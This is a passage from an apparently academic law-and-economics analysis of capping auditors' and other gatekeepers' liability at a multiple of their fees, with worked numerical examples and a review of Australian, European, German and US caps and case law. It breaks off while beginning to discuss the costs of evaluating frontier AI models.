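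Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan show that this advantage can disappear. In Shavell's model, a careless party pays for every accident, including those that would have happened anyway. In practice, a defendant can often escape liability by proving that its carelessness made no difference. Out of a hundred careless audits in the example, three end in harm, and careful work would have prevented one of the three. If the gatekeeper has to pay only for that one, careful work again lowers its chance of having to pay by only one percentage point, so the cap has to exceed $50 million, as it does under strict liability. Auditors probably fall between these two cases. An auditor may be able to prove that a forgery would have fooled anyone, but in many cases nobody can say what a better audit would have found.

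MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, finds that when care costs money, a party that cannot pay its debts may even take more care under strict liability than under a fault rule. It can no longer lose in court what it has spent on care, so care effectively costs it less than the amount spent. But as Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan point out, a legal cap stays the same however much the defendant spends on care. MacMinn's result therefore matters for gatekeepers whose assets are smaller than the cap, but not for a large firm whose liability the cap limits.

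### Courts' mistakes and the cost of proof

Supporters of strict liability reply that courts make mistakes about fault. In the $500,000 example, fault-based liability keeps its advantage until courts are wrong in 40 per cent of cases, assuming they are equally likely to blame a careful gatekeeper and to excuse a careless one. If they are wrong in a quarter of cases, the cap under fault-based liability has to exceed $28.6 million instead of $16.7 million, which is still well below the $50 million needed under strict liability. An error rate of 40 per cent is conceivable in a field without settled standards, but it is close to the 50 per cent that tossing a coin would produce.

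The cost of proof is a more convincing reason to prefer strict liability. Victims who cannot afford to prove fault may not sue at all, which lowers q. In the example, fault-based liability loses its advantage if victims are a third as likely to recover under it as under strict liability. If 90 per cent recovered under strict liability and 30 per cent under the fault rule, the cap would have to exceed about $56 million under both. A gap that large seems quite possible when the evidence is an auditor's working papers and the dispute is about professional judgement.

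Spier and Van Loo agree that strict liability is simpler for courts, and think this is particularly useful for digital harms because the technology for preventing them changes fast. They also expect it to bring many more lawsuits, since victims can win without proving anyone was careless, although each case should be shorter. For harms that reasonable care would prevent, they conclude that a fault rule could give adequate incentives at a lower cost. They would consider strict liability for activities that remain very dangerous even when everyone is careful.

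That division of labour makes sense when the defendant can pay for all the harm. It works poorly for a gatekeeper whose liability is capped, because a cap weakens strict liability most where careful work removes little of the danger. A gatekeeper whose best efforts would reduce the risk only slightly has almost no reason to make them if it would owe the same $10 million when harm still occurred.

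A cap may suit fault-based liability better than strict liability. Huang observes that gatekeepers who fear a court's mistakes do more than the law requires, for example by turning away clients who merely look suspicious, and that larger penalties make this worse. A moderate cap would reduce that excess caution. The penalty could still be large enough to make the required work worthwhile, provided that victims could afford to prove their case.

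## Would gatekeepers stay in business, and what would they charge?

A gatekeeper that faces more liability will want to charge more. But when its liability is capped at a multiple of its fee, charging more also raises the cap, so it has to work out its price and its liability together.

### The lowest fee a gatekeeper can accept

A gatekeeper will leave the market unless its fee covers the cost of its work plus the liability it expects. This is the participation condition. Under strict liability with a cap of k times the fee, and a harm larger than the cap, the condition is

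F ≥ c + q × p × kF.

The fee appears on both sides. Collecting it on the left gives F × (1 − qpk) ≥ c, so the lowest acceptable fee is

F = c / (1 − qpk).

Suppose a careful audit costs $1 million and the multiple is 10. If the auditor has a 1 per cent chance of having to pay (q × p), it needs a fee of about $1.11 million to break even. At 5 per cent it needs $2 million, half of which covers expected liability. At 10 per cent, every extra dollar of fee adds a dollar of expected liability, so no fee can cover the auditor's costs as long as the harm exceeds the cap.

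A large enough fee raises the cap above the harm. If the harm is $500 million, this happens once the fee passes $50 million. The auditor then breaks even at $51 million, which is what it would have to charge with no cap. The table compares the lowest acceptable fees under different limits, for the same audit and harm.

| Chance that the auditor pays (q × p) | Cap of 10 times the fee | Fixed cap of $10 million | 5 per cent share of the harm | No limit |
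|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | $1.11 million | $1.1 million | $1.25 million | $6 million |
| 5 per cent | $2 million | $1.5 million | $2.25 million | $26 million |
| 8 per cent | $5 million | $1.8 million | $3 million | $41 million |
| 10 per cent | $51 million | $2 million | $3.5 million | $51 million |

Most company audits probably belong near the top of the table. There were about 80 securities class action settlements in 2000, when American stock markets listed several thousand companies, so an average company's chance of a settlement was around 1 per cent a year. At that rate, a multiple of 10 adds about a tenth to the price of an audit, which most clients could afford.

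The participation condition also limits how high the multiple can go. An auditor with n years of fees at stake will refuse to sign accounts it knows to be false only if k is above n / (q × p), but it can find a workable fee only if k is below 1 / (q × p). Both conditions can be met because q × p, the chance of having to pay, is much higher for an auditor that knowingly approves a fraud than for one that has done a careful audit and found nothing. If it were the same for both, no multiple would work when a year or more of fees was at stake. If the chances are 20 per cent and 1 per cent, and five years of fees are at stake, any multiple between 25 and 100 will work. A multiple of 30 would raise the fee to about $1.43 million. The range narrows as careful work becomes less informative, and it disappears if a gatekeeper can't tell dangerous clients from safe ones.

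Fault-based liability makes the condition easier to meet. If harm follows 5 per cent of careful audits and courts wrongly blame the auditor in a tenth of those cases, the fee falls from $2 million to about $1.05 million. American courts and legislators gave online platforms broad immunity partly because they feared that liability would make platforms cut services or close. Spier and Van Loo think this fear should influence the choice between strict and fault-based liability and the size of damages, but shouldn't rule out liability.

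### Charging more for a risky client

An auditor may suspect a client without being able to prove anything. Partnoy gives the example of Ernst & Young, which received warnings about an accounting scheme at its client HealthSouth nearly a year before the scheme came to light. The audit partners could not confirm the warnings, but the warnings were still relevant to how much the firm might owe. An auditor in that position might want to keep the client and charge more for the risk.

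Under a fixed cap of $10 million, if the chance of paying rises from 1 to 5 per cent, the auditor's expected liability rises by $400,000, and it adds that amount to its fee. If the cap is instead 10 times the fee, the extra $400,000 raises the cap by $4 million, which adds another $200,000 of expected liability. The auditor must raise its fee again to cover that, which raises the cap again, and the fee has to reach $2 million before it covers the risk. After expected liability, the auditor keeps 90 cents of each extra dollar it charges a client with a 1 per cent chance of leading to a payout, but only 20 cents if the chance is 8 per cent.

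This is Partnoy's pricing objection, and the arithmetic supports it. It matters mainly for very risky clients, whom auditors would tend to turn away instead of charging more. Turning away a suspected fraud may be a good result, since a surcharge would compensate the auditor for the risk without warning investors. It is a worse result when the client is an innocent company that merely looks suspicious, or one with a risky but valuable product.

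Legislators could exclude a declared risk surcharge from the fee used to set the cap. But a dishonest client could then disguise a bribe as a surcharge, and the fee multiple would no longer discourage the auditor from taking it.

### Why honest clients may leave first

Auditors often don't know which clients are risky. Finding out everything a client knows about itself is too expensive, and clients cannot credibly promise that they have disclosed it all, so Partnoy expects auditors to charge everyone for the average risk. Hamdani argues that a higher uniform price may cause adverse selection, in which only law-abiding clients leave and wrongdoers stay.

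An invented example shows how this can happen. An auditor has one honest client and one dishonest client, and cannot tell them apart. Each audit costs $1 million to carry out. The honest client will never cause a claim, and the audit is worth $1.5 million to it. The dishonest client has an 8 per cent chance of causing a claim that makes the auditor pay the full capped amount, but it would pay up to $6 million for the audit because it expects to profit from false accounts.

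1. With no liability, the auditor charges $1 million and both clients stay.
2. The law makes the auditor strictly liable for up to ten times its fee. Its average chance of paying is 4 per cent, so it has to charge each client about $1.67 million.
3. The honest client leaves, because the audit is worth only $1.5 million to it.
4. The auditor now has only the dishonest client, with an 8 per cent chance of a claim, and has to charge $5 million. The dishonest client is still willing to pay.

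An auditor that worked this out would presumably refuse the remaining client, and nobody would get an audit. In either case, the honest company loses its access to investors because of a risk it did not create.

The result depends on dishonest clients being willing to pay more than honest ones. In *Holding Platforms Liable*, Hua and Spier (2024) work out when this is true, using a model of an online platform that charges both harmful and safe firms for access to its users. The harmful firms gain more from access but are more likely to pay damages. If they expect to pay enough in damages, they will be the first to leave when the platform raises its price.

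In the auditing example, the dishonest client gains $4.5 million more from an audit than the honest one does. If the dishonest client had an 8 per cent chance of having to pay damages itself, those damages would have to exceed $56.25 million to outweigh this advantage. If they were $60 million, it would pay at most $1.2 million for the audit. The auditor could then charge $1.3 million, which would keep the honest client and deter the dishonest one. But a company that has committed a large fraud is often bankrupt by the time anyone sues it. Higher prices are therefore least likely to screen out wrongdoers when they cannot pay damages, which is also when victims most need someone else to be liable.

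Monitoring applicants can reverse the result. Suppose that 100 honest and 100 dishonest companies apply for audits, and that a preliminary check costing $100,000 per applicant catches 90 of the dishonest ones. The auditor turns those away and audits the other 110. It spends $20 million on the checks and $110 million on the audits, and expects 0.8 claims, each for ten times its fee. It breaks even at a fee of about $1.27 million, which honest companies are willing to pay. Without liability, the auditor would have no reason to pay for the checks. Liability therefore helps when it leads auditors to run checks that are cheap and accurate enough, but it can ruin the market when they respond only by raising their fees.

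Hua and Spier also find that too much liability can lead gatekeepers to check too much, just as it leads Hamdani's website host to remove too many photographs. In an invented example, a harmful client gains 40 and has a 50 per cent chance of doing 100 of harm, so society loses 10 on average when it gets through. The gatekeeper charges every client 20. If it has to pay 60 when harm occurs, it expects to pay 30 and collects 20, so it loses the same 10 as society and has the right incentive to block harmful clients. If it had to pay the full 100, it would lose 30 on each one and spend too much on finding them. The example counts the harmful client's gain as a benefit to society, which makes much more sense for a risky but useful product than for fraud.

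### Measuring the fee

Partnoy's other practical objection is that revenue is hard to define and that gatekeepers would have a reason to keep the figure low. He thought clients would want it high, so the two might negotiate a fair figure, though at some cost. This is optimistic, because managers who want a compliant auditor have no reason to insist on a high figure, and the investors who would benefit from one aren't part of the negotiations.

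A law could base the cap on everything the client pays (gross revenue) or on what remains after the cost of the work (net revenue). If the cap were ten times revenue, an auditor that collects $5 million and spends $4 million would face a cap of $50 million on the gross figure and $10 million on the net one. But the auditor could shrink the net figure by charging more of its overheads to that client. Gross revenue is harder to manipulate, but using it penalises thorough work. An auditor that bills $1 million for a careful audit would face a cap of $10 million, while one that bills $300,000 for a perfunctory audit would face a cap of only $3 million.

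If the cap depended only on audit fees, an auditor could lower it by charging little for the audit and making its money on consulting. Counting all revenue from the client would prevent this, but would make the auditor's consulting less competitive. With a cap of ten times revenue and a 1 per cent chance of paying it, each dollar of consulting revenue would carry ten cents of expected liability. A rival that did not audit the client would not have this cost. Auditors might therefore give up consulting for their audit clients, as many reformers have wanted them to.

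Clients can also pay through affiliates. The client's parent company might pay a foreign firm in the auditor's network, so that the payment never appears in the accounts of the firm that signs the audit. The law could count all payments between the two groups, but it would then have to define each group, and a national audit firm could owe ten times what a legally separate firm abroad had received.

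Free and subsidised work is harder to deal with because the cap shrinks with the fee. Some AI evaluators charge the developer nothing, so their cap would be zero. Legislators could set a minimum cap in dollars, but a minimum that suits large clients may be too high for small ones. If the minimum were $5 million and an auditor had a 1 per cent chance of paying it, an audit that costs $50,000 to carry out would need a fee of $100,000 to cover the expected liability. Basing the cap on the normal price of the work avoids this problem but requires someone to estimate the market price of an unusual service.

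The cap also depends on when the client pays. Suppose a client that normally pays $1 million a year pays an extra $10 million in the year of a fraud. With a multiple of ten, a cap based on average fees over five years would be $30 million, while one based on the highest year, as Coffee proposed, would be $110 million. Using the highest year protects better against bribes, but a single legitimate project, such as help with a merger, would keep the cap high for years afterwards. The client could also bring Coffee's cap down to $30 million by spreading the extra $10 million evenly over five years. To prevent this, the law could count the whole sum in the year the parties agreed to it, but investigators would have to find evidence of the agreement, and bribes are seldom agreed in writing.

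Legislators also have to decide which years' fees count toward the cap. If the period ends when the auditor signs the accounts, the auditor knows its maximum liability in advance, but the client can reward it later without raising the cap. If later years count, a fee increase in 2026 could raise what the auditor owes for accounts it signed in 2024. A longer period includes more delayed payments and also keeps the cap high after a client has shrunk.

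A fee multiple is still workable. Listed companies in the United States already publish what they pay their auditors each year, and they separate audit fees from other fees. The most serious weakness is the lower cap for cheap work, because it would remain even if everyone reported their fees honestly.

### When several clients fail at once

A cap on a gatekeeper's liability for each client does not cap its total liability. If the cap is ten times fees, a firm with 200 clients that each pay $1 million a year could owe $10 million per client, or $2 billion in total, which is ten times its annual revenue.

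The participation condition does not account for this danger because it uses only averages. Suppose the firm can pay five full claims in a year before it runs out of money. It has 200 clients, each with a 1 per cent chance of causing a claim that year, so it expects two claims. If the clients' failures are unrelated, the firm will face six or more claims in only about 1.6 per cent of years.

But failures often have a common cause. An audit firm may use the same flawed method for every client, or a stock market bubble may hide many frauds that come out together when it bursts, as in 2001 and 2002. Suppose there is a 1 in 20 chance each year of an event that raises every client's chance of a claim to 10 per cent. In such a year the firm would expect 20 claims, costing $200 million. If the chance were about 0.5 per cent in other years, the average would still be about 1 per cent and the lowest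 acceptable fee would be the same, but the firm would go bankrupt about once in 20 years.

A second cap, on the firm's total liability in a year, would let it survive a bad year. But if that cap were $50 million in this example, then after five claims the firm would have no more to lose from further failures, and the victims would have to share the $50 million or compete to sue first.

Cunningham (2007), in *Securitizing Audit Failure Risk*, reports that each of the four largest audit firms had annual revenue approaching $20 billion at the time. They faced perhaps a dozen routine claims a year, typically for between $10,000 and $250,000, and occasionally a very large one. Five settlements up to 2004 had exceeded $100 million, and the largest was $335 million. Payments of that size had not destroyed a large firm, but executives worried about claims of $3 billion to $10 billion. Cunningham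 cites two statistical models from 2006 that gave a high probability that litigation would force one of the four out of business in the medium term. All four were still operating when Coffee wrote about them in 2019, which suggests that the models were too pessimistic or the firms were lucky.

Cunningham points out that neither caps on damages nor insurance can do much about criminal liability, which is rare but can destroy a firm. A cap would not have protected Arthur Andersen from its indictment, for example.

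### What insurance changes

A gatekeeper can buy insurance to replace the risk of a ruinous claim with a yearly premium. It is then more likely to survive a bad year, but it pays more on average, because the insurer has expenses and wants a profit. If premiums are 30 per cent higher than expected claims, the lowest acceptable fee for the $1 million audit rises from $1.11 million to about $1.15 million when the chance of paying is 1 per cent. At 5 per cent, it rises from $2 million to about $2.86 million. Insurance therefore makes risky clients even harder to serve, unless the gatekeeper insures only against the largest claims. Partnoy suggests gatekeepers could do this by reinsuring their liability above a certain amount.

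Insurance also weakens the gatekeeper's reason to be careful, but less so if the gatekeeper pays the first part of each claim. An uninsured auditor that pays a $10 million claim for a $500 million harm bears 2 per cent of the harm. If it has insurance and pays only the first $3 million, its share falls to 0.6 per cent, before allowing for any later rise in its premium.

Cunningham thinks ordinary professional insurance has a structural weakness, because the auditor monitors the client while somebody else bears the risk. Small and medium-sized audit firms still buy it. The largest firms did too, but in the late 1970s and early 1980s they began to insure themselves through captive insurers, insurance companies that they own. Cunningham considers this a rational choice, and probably a better system, because the firm that does the monitoring also bears the losses. Others took it as a sign that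 the firms could no longer find affordable cover. Cunningham is tentative about his view because the audit firms publish almost nothing about their finances. A captive insurer leaves the firm exposed to a very bad year, because the money in it is ultimately the firm's own.

For those years, Cunningham proposes catastrophe bonds as an alternative to capping damages. Investors would lend money and receive interest, but lose some or all of what they lent if an audit failure caused losses above an agreed level. Such bonds have covered hurricanes and floods since the mid-1990s, though by 2007 nobody had used them for professional liability. They could keep an audit firm in business after a huge claim without reducing what victims recover. They might also give auditors a reason to improve their work, if investors demanded more interest from careless firms. But unlike a hurricane, an audit failure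 becomes more likely if the audit firm cuts corners. Bond investors would also know even less than an insurer about the quality of the firm's work.

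## Liability caps already in use for auditors and certifiers

Several countries already limit what an auditor can owe, and Australia has tied the limit to the fee. Nearly all of these caps protect careless auditors but not dishonest ones. Coffee proposed strict liability capped at a multiple of fees mainly to deter dishonest auditors, and it would have made careful auditors pay too. The existing caps therefore show more about whether a fee multiple is workable than about how auditors would respond to strict liability.

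### Australia's multiple of ten

New South Wales' *Professional Standards Act 1994* lets a professional association draw up a scheme that limits its members' liability, subject to a public council's approval. In return, the association must show how it will get its members to manage their risks. The limit may be a fixed sum or a multiple of the charge for the work. Other Australian states and territories have similar laws.

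Chartered accountants had a multiple of 10 under the Australian Capital Territory's *Civil Law (Wrongs) Approved Institute of Chartered Accountants in Australia (ACT) Scheme* (2008). For audit work done after 1 July 2009, the most an auditor could owe on a claim, in Australian dollars, was

max { $1 million, min (10F, $75 million) }.

The cap is ten times the fee, with a floor of $1 million and a ceiling of $75 million. If a company pays $300,000 for a negligent audit and loses $20 million as a result, the auditor owes $3 million. If the fee were $60,000, the floor would apply and the auditor would owe $1 million, or almost 17 times its fee. If the fee were $10 million and the loss $200 million, the ceiling would apply and the auditor would owe $75 million, or 7.5 times its fee.

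F in this formula is a reasonable charge for the work, which may differ from what the client paid. To determine it, a court considers the actual fee and what a competent accountant would ordinarily have charged. An auditor that did $300,000 of work for free, hoping to sell the client consulting later, could therefore face a cap of $3 million.

For insolvency work, the cap was ten times the highest annual fee the firm had billed for such an engagement in the three years before it began the work, up to $20 million. Coffee's cap also uses the highest recent year, but this one excluded fees billed after the work began.

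The schemes also address the judgment-proof problem. Accountants could rely on the 2008 cap only if they satisfied the court that they had insurance, business assets or both worth at least as much as the cap. The Professional Standards Councils' *Judicial consideration* includes a New South Wales ruling that a scheme doesn't apply unless the accountant's insurance policy meets the required standard. If legal costs use up part of the policy, the accountant still owes the client the difference.

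The Australian caps protect auditors less than they appear to. Under the New South Wales Act, the limit applies to each claim, so several claims from the same event can add up to more than the cap. If ten investors could each bring a separate $5 million claim against an auditor with a $3 million cap, the auditor might owe $30 million in total. People with a joint interest in a claim count as one claimant. Coffee's cap was meant to limit an auditor's total liability for a client's failure, which protects the auditor better but leaves investors a smaller sum to share.

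The Act's cap does not cover fraud, dishonesty, breach of trust, or most claims for death or personal injury. An auditor that finds a fraud and signs anyway can therefore owe the full loss. A legislature that copied the cap with these exclusions would not need to set the multiple high enough to deter dishonest auditors, because it would apply only to careless ones.

Commonwealth regulations come a little closer to a test of strict liability. Rules such as the Australian Government's *Treasury Laws Amendment (Professional Standards Schemes No. 3) Regulations 2024* (2024) extend listed schemes to claims for misleading or deceptive conduct, which in Australia generally don't require proof of carelessness. But an audit report is an opinion, and courts usually ask whether the auditor had reasonable grounds for it, so these claims still involve much of the inquiry into fault.

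### From a multiple to fee bands

Australian accountants have since moved away from a simple multiple of fees. The Australian Capital Territory's *Civil Law (Wrongs) Institute of Chartered Accountants in Australia (ACT) Scheme 2013* (2013) capped the Big Four's liability at $75 million for any audit and kept the cap for other firms at 10 times their fee. For a Big Four firm that charged $1 million, the cap rose from $10 million to $75 million.

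The current scheme, the Australian Capital Territory's *Civil Law (Wrongs) Chartered Accountants Australia and New Zealand Professional Standards Scheme* (2025), runs until July 2030 and uses bands for all firms. The bands probably predate 2025, since the Australian Government's *Treasury Laws Amendment (Professional Standards Schemes) Regulations 2025* (2025) came with an explanation that the scheme did not differ significantly from its predecessor.

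| Audit fee | Cap since July 2025 | Cap as a multiple of the fee | Cap under the 2008 formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $100,000 | $2 million | More than 20 | $1 million |
| $100,000 to $300,000 | $5 million | 17 to 50 | $1 million to $3 million |
| $300,000 to $500,000 | $10 million | 20 to 33 | $3 million to $5 million |
| $500,000 to $1 million | $20 million | 20 to 40 | $5 million to $10 million |
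| $1 million to $2.5 million | $50 million | 20 to 50 | $10 million to $25 million |
| $2.5 million or more | $75 million | 30 or less | $25 million to $75 million |

For most audits, victims can recover at least twice as much under the bands as under the old formula. The bands also partly address Partnoy's objection about charging risky clients more, because an auditor that charges $1.2 million can add a $1 million surcharge and its cap stays at $50 million.

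But this gives auditors a reason to keep their fees just below a threshold. When the fee rises from $999,000 to $1 million, the cap jumps by $30 million. If the auditor had a 1 per cent chance of paying the full cap, the jump would add $300,000 to its expected liability, so it would rather charge $999,000 than any fee between $1 million and about $1.3 million. A careful auditor would normally face a lower chance under a fault rule, so the distortion may be small in Australia, but strict liability would increase it.

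Other Australian accounting schemes base the cap on the size of the firm. Under the Australian Capital Territory's *Civil Law (Wrongs) CPA Australia Professional Standards Scheme 2025*, the cap for audits is $2 million for firms with annual fee income below $10 million, $10 million for those between $10 million and $20 million, and $75 million for those above $20 million. The Institute of Public Accountants has only two tiers, with a cap of $2 million for firms below $10 million in annual fee income and $10 million for those above. A large CPA firm could therefore owe up to 1,500 times its fee for a $50,000 audit. Undercharging a particular client does not lower the firm's cap, but a small firm's cap stays at $2 million even for its most important client.

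### Europe's 2008 recommendation

The European Commission considered capping auditors' liability at a multiple of their fees but decided not to require it. In its non-binding *Commission Recommendation of 5 June 2008* (2008), it asked member states to limit auditors' liability but let them choose the method. *New Trends in Auditor Liability* (2011) lists the three methods the Commission suggested: a cap, liability in proportion to the auditor's responsibility, or an agreement between auditor and client. According to *EU Commission issues Recommendation regarding statutory auditors' liability* (2008), from Ireland's audit regulator, IAASA, the limit was not to cover intentional breaches of duty or prevent injured parties from getting fair compensation.

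The Commission mainly worried that a large claim might destroy one of the Big Four and that smaller firms were too afraid of lawsuits to take its place. Charlie McCreevy, the commissioner responsible, said that unlimited liability with insufficient insurance was "no longer tenable" (Insurance Journal, *EU Seeks to Limit Auditor Liability to Boost Sector, Attract Insurance*, 2008).

The evidence came largely from a 2006 study by the consultancy London Economics, which the European Commission's *Impact assessment* (2008) relies on. London Economics estimated that a Big Four firm could absorb a loss of between €170 million and €365 million, depending on the firm. In 2005, European firms in the six largest networks faced 16 claims above €160 million, including five above €750 million. Settlements averaged about 12 per cent of the claim, or €90 million on a claim of €750 million. But about a fifth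 of cases settled for 25 to 40 per cent, or up to €300 million on the same claim. A Big Four firm could therefore have afforded an average settlement, but might not have been able to afford an unusually large one, or two in quick succession.

These estimates support a cap of perhaps €150 million far better than the lower caps that European countries had. Belgium capped liability at €12 million for audits of listed companies and €3 million for others, and Germany at €4 million and €1 million. Austria's caps ranged from €2 million to €12 million. The Commission thought countries had chosen low figures to help medium-sized audit firms, for which a cap of €100 million would be no protection. A single cap can't do well at both keeping the Big Four in business and helping their smaller rivals.

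Of the 85 responses to the public consultation, 66 per cent favoured some limit on liability and 29 per cent opposed it. Every respondent from the audit profession was in favour, so opinion among the others was much more evenly divided. Auditors who wanted a cap preferred one based on audit fees. Medium-sized firms and investors feared "fee dumping", in which auditors would shift their charges from audits to other services. Australia's reasonable-charge test might have reduced this risk.

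In 2008, Britain began to allow auditors to negotiate liability limits with their clients, but a court can raise a limit that is below what is fair and reasonable. Major British investors had already said they would not accept a fixed cap. Their resistance is some evidence for Coffee's view that shareholders and managers want different things from an auditor, since a manager may be happy to accept lower auditor liability in exchange for a lower fee.

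Belgium offers the best evidence that a cap can make insurance easier to get. Insurers had cancelled the Belgian auditors' collective policy because lawsuits were increasing. After the cap took effect in 2006, insurers renewed the policy at no higher cost and raised the cover from €1.9 million to €3 million or €12 million, depending on the client. However, the Belgian Big Four firms reported no change in their premiums. Much of their risk came from international audits, and a Belgian cap does not bind foreign courts.

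The evidence on competition is weaker. The Big Four's share of public company audits was 83 per cent in Germany, against 98 per cent in Britain and 97 per cent in the United States. The Commission attributed Germany's lower share partly to its cap. But the share was only 61 per cent in France, which had no cap. French listed companies must hire two auditors, which makes it easier for smaller firms to enter the market. Germany may also have had many medium-sized audit firms for reasons unrelated to liability.

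The Commission also said that audit quality in Belgium had not generally declined since the country introduced its cap, and that investors in Germany and Austria did not think the caps there did any harm. It gave no measurements to support either statement. It mainly argued that independent inspections would improve quality more than lawsuits would. That is plausible, but it does not show that a cap is harmless where inspections are weak.

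### Germany before and after Wirecard

Germany has capped auditors' liability since 1931. In June 2020 Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed after admitting that €1.9 billion on its balance sheet probably did not exist. Ernst & Young had audited Wirecard for years, and the cap for a negligent audit of a listed company was €4 million, about 0.2 per cent of that amount.

Parliament responded with the Act to Strengthen Financial Market Integrity (2021), which raised the caps and treated gross negligence separately for the first time.

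| Audited company | Old cap for any negligence | New cap for ordinary negligence | New cap for gross negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed company | €4 million | €16 million | None: liability is unlimited |
| Unlisted bank or insurer | €1 million | €4 million | €32 million |
| Other company that must have an audit | €1 million | €1.5 million | €12 million |

Wirecard's collapse convinced German legislators that the old €4 million cap was too low, although the case doesn't prove that the cap caused bad auditing, since Enron collapsed in a country without one. The legislators' solution gives auditors a strong reason to avoid gross carelessness without exposing them to ruin for an ordinary mistake. However, it requires courts to tell the two apart, a distinction that strict liability would not permit.

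The German cap also has little bearing on auditors' liability to investors. It mainly limits what the audited company can recover. Investors generally have no claim against an auditor for ordinary negligence and usually have to prove something close to intentional wrongdoing, which is not capped.

### American underwriters under section 11(e)

The United States also caps liability for some gatekeepers, but the cap is based on the value of the securities they sell rather than the fees they charge. Underwriters who lack a due diligence defence can be liable under section 11 of the Securities Act for errors in a registration statement. Section 11(e) limits each underwriter's damages to the total public offering price of the securities it underwrote. Congress added this limit in 1934, a year after passing the Act.

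Suppose a company sells $1 billion of shares, one bank underwrites $100 million of them for a 2 per cent fee, and investors lose $600 million. Section 11(e) caps the bank's liability at $100 million, which is 50 times its $2 million fee and a sixth of the loss. A cap of 10 times its fee would limit its liability to $20 million. If the bank charged 0.5 per cent, the section 11(e) cap would still be $100 million, but this would be 200 times its fee.

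The bank therefore can't lower its cap by cutting its fee, and it can charge a risky client more without raising the cap. It can lower the cap only by underwriting fewer securities, which also reduces its business. The cap doesn't protect a bank that knowingly received a benefit from the company that the other underwriters didn't share proportionately. This exception makes it harder for a company to buy one bank's cooperation.

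Section 11(e) shows that legislators can base a cap on the size of the transaction and that underwriters can operate under such a cap for decades. It works because investors can't lose more on a share than they paid for it, so the offering price limits the possible harm. The price of many other products that need a certificate sets no such limit. For example, an oil spill from a ship could cause more damage than the ship's price.

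### A ship inspector's $85,000 fee

Courts can also take a small fee into account without a statutory cap. *Sundance Cruises Corporation v. the American Bureau of Shipping* (Second Circuit, 1993) concerned a classification society, a private body that sets standards for ships and inspects them. In June 1984 the American Bureau of Shipping (ABS) certified the cruise ship Sundancer. Later that month the ship hit an underwater rock off British Columbia. It was designed to stay afloat with two compartments flooded, but water spread through two holes in a bulkhead and through drainage pipes without valves, and the ship sank at a nearby pier. ABS had not reported the holes or the missing valves.

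The owners had paid ABS $85,000 and sued for $264 million, including punitive damages. The claim was about 3,100 times the fee. (The judgment ends by describing the liability as seven hundred times the fee, without explaining the figure.)

The owners lost their claim against ABS, which had issued the ship's safety certificates on behalf of the Bahamas, where the ship was registered. Bahamian law gave ABS immunity for that work if it was done in good faith, but the immunity did not cover a separate classification certificate that the owners needed for insurance. For that certificate, the court treated the gap between ABS's fee and the owners' claim as strong evidence that the parties had not meant ABS to bear the loss. The court added that "the ship classification industry could not continue to exist under such terms".

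The ratio of the judgment to the fee does not by itself show whether a certifier can afford the liability, which also depends on how often it has to pay. If one inspection in 100,000 led to a $264 million judgment, the expected cost would be $2,640 per inspection, which an $85,000 fee might well cover. At one in 3,100, the expected cost would use up the whole fee. The court did not estimate how likely such a judgment was. A single judgment might still have ruined ABS if ABS could not insure against it, but that is a different argument from the one about the fee.

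The court's second reason, which it said was probably the more important, was that the owners were responsible for the ship and controlled it. They resembled a driver who causes an accident and then sues the licensing office for issuing a licence. The judges distinguished this from a suit by an injured outsider who had relied on the certificate, such as a buyer who sues a weigher for certifying the wrong quantity of beans.

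*Sundance* is therefore weak support for capping what a gatekeeper owes to strangers. A low fee may show what liability a client agreed to, because the client can bargain over both together, but a passenger has made no such bargain. Liability in the case was also all-or-nothing, whereas a fee multiple limits the amount owed. With a multiple of 10, ABS would have owed at most $850,000 if it was liable at all, and the owners would have borne the rest of their loss.

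### Studies of weaker liability

The best-known research on liability and audit quality mostly covers changes to liability other than caps. Several studies examine the effects of a 1995 US law that weakened investors' lawsuits over securities fraud. If the threat of lawsuits improves audits, audit quality should have fallen after it passed.

Geiger and Raghunandan (2001), in *Bankruptcies, Audit Reports, and the Reform Act*, examined the last audit reports of American companies that went bankrupt before and after the Reform Act. After the law took effect, auditors were less likely to have warned that the company might not survive. Every company in the sample failed, so a missing warning was a real loss to investors. But the economic boom of the late 1990s may have made auditors more optimistic.

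Lee and Mande (2003) studied the same law's effect on companies' reported profits, which depend partly on managers' estimates. After 1995, clients of the six largest audit firms made more use of these estimates to raise their reported profits, while clients of smaller firms did not. This fits the judgment-proof problem, since the large firms had the most money to lose in court and weaker liability should have changed their behaviour most.

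Comparing American states with each other avoids the problem of comparing two periods. Anantharaman, Pittman and Wans (2016), in *State Liability Regimes within the United States and Auditor Reporting*, found that auditors were more likely to warn about financially distressed clients in states where auditors faced greater liability. A warning can frighten off the lenders that a struggling company needs, so more warnings aren't always better. The study shows that auditors respond to liability, but not how much liability is best.

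British evidence points the other way. Lennox and Li (2012), in *The Consequences of Protecting Audit Partners' Personal Assets from the Threat of Liability*, studied audit firms that became limited liability partnerships, which protect partners' personal wealth from claims against the firm. They found no evidence that the firms' audits got worse or that their fees fell. Reputation and regulation may have been enough to keep the partners careful, or the change may have reduced their liability only slightly, because the firms' own assets were still at risk and British investors already had little scope to sue auditors. A cap of ten times the fee would limit what the firm itself could lose, so it might have a larger effect.

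## AI evaluation, where fees are small and possible harm is very large

A cap of ten times the fee suits company audits partly because audit fees are not tiny compared with ordinary investor losses. On Partnoy's figures, that cap would cover more than half of an average settlement. The gap between fee and harm is far wider in frontier AI evaluation. Under the 2026 federal texts, property damage counts as catastrophic only above $1 billion, and an evaluator may charge less than an auditor.

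### What evaluations cost and who pays for them

Computing is the easiest evaluation cost to find figures for. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) estimated what it cost in April 2025 to run some standard tests, or benchmarks. Cybench, which measures hacking skill, cost about $197 on OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and $1.57 on the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. GAIA Level 3, a set of difficult tasks for AI assistants, cost $1,265 on GPT-4.5 and about $9 on DeepSeek-R1. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reports that a coding benchmark had come to cost thousands of dollars on some models, and that one group spent $5,000 testing how GPT-4 handled very long documents. It also found that benchmarking had not become cheaper overall, even though the price of any given level of performance had fallen sharply. It attributes this to people wanting to test better models, which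 are larger and write out much longer reasoning.

Staff cost far more than computing. METR, a nonprofit that tests whether AI agents could escape their developers' control, spent $8.2 million in 2024, about half of it on pay, according to ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*. Its best-paid researcher received about $244,000. Barnes, METR's founder, says it has to compete for staff with the companies whose models it assesses. If six people who each cost $300,000 a year spend two months on one model, the evaluation costs $300,000 before any computing.

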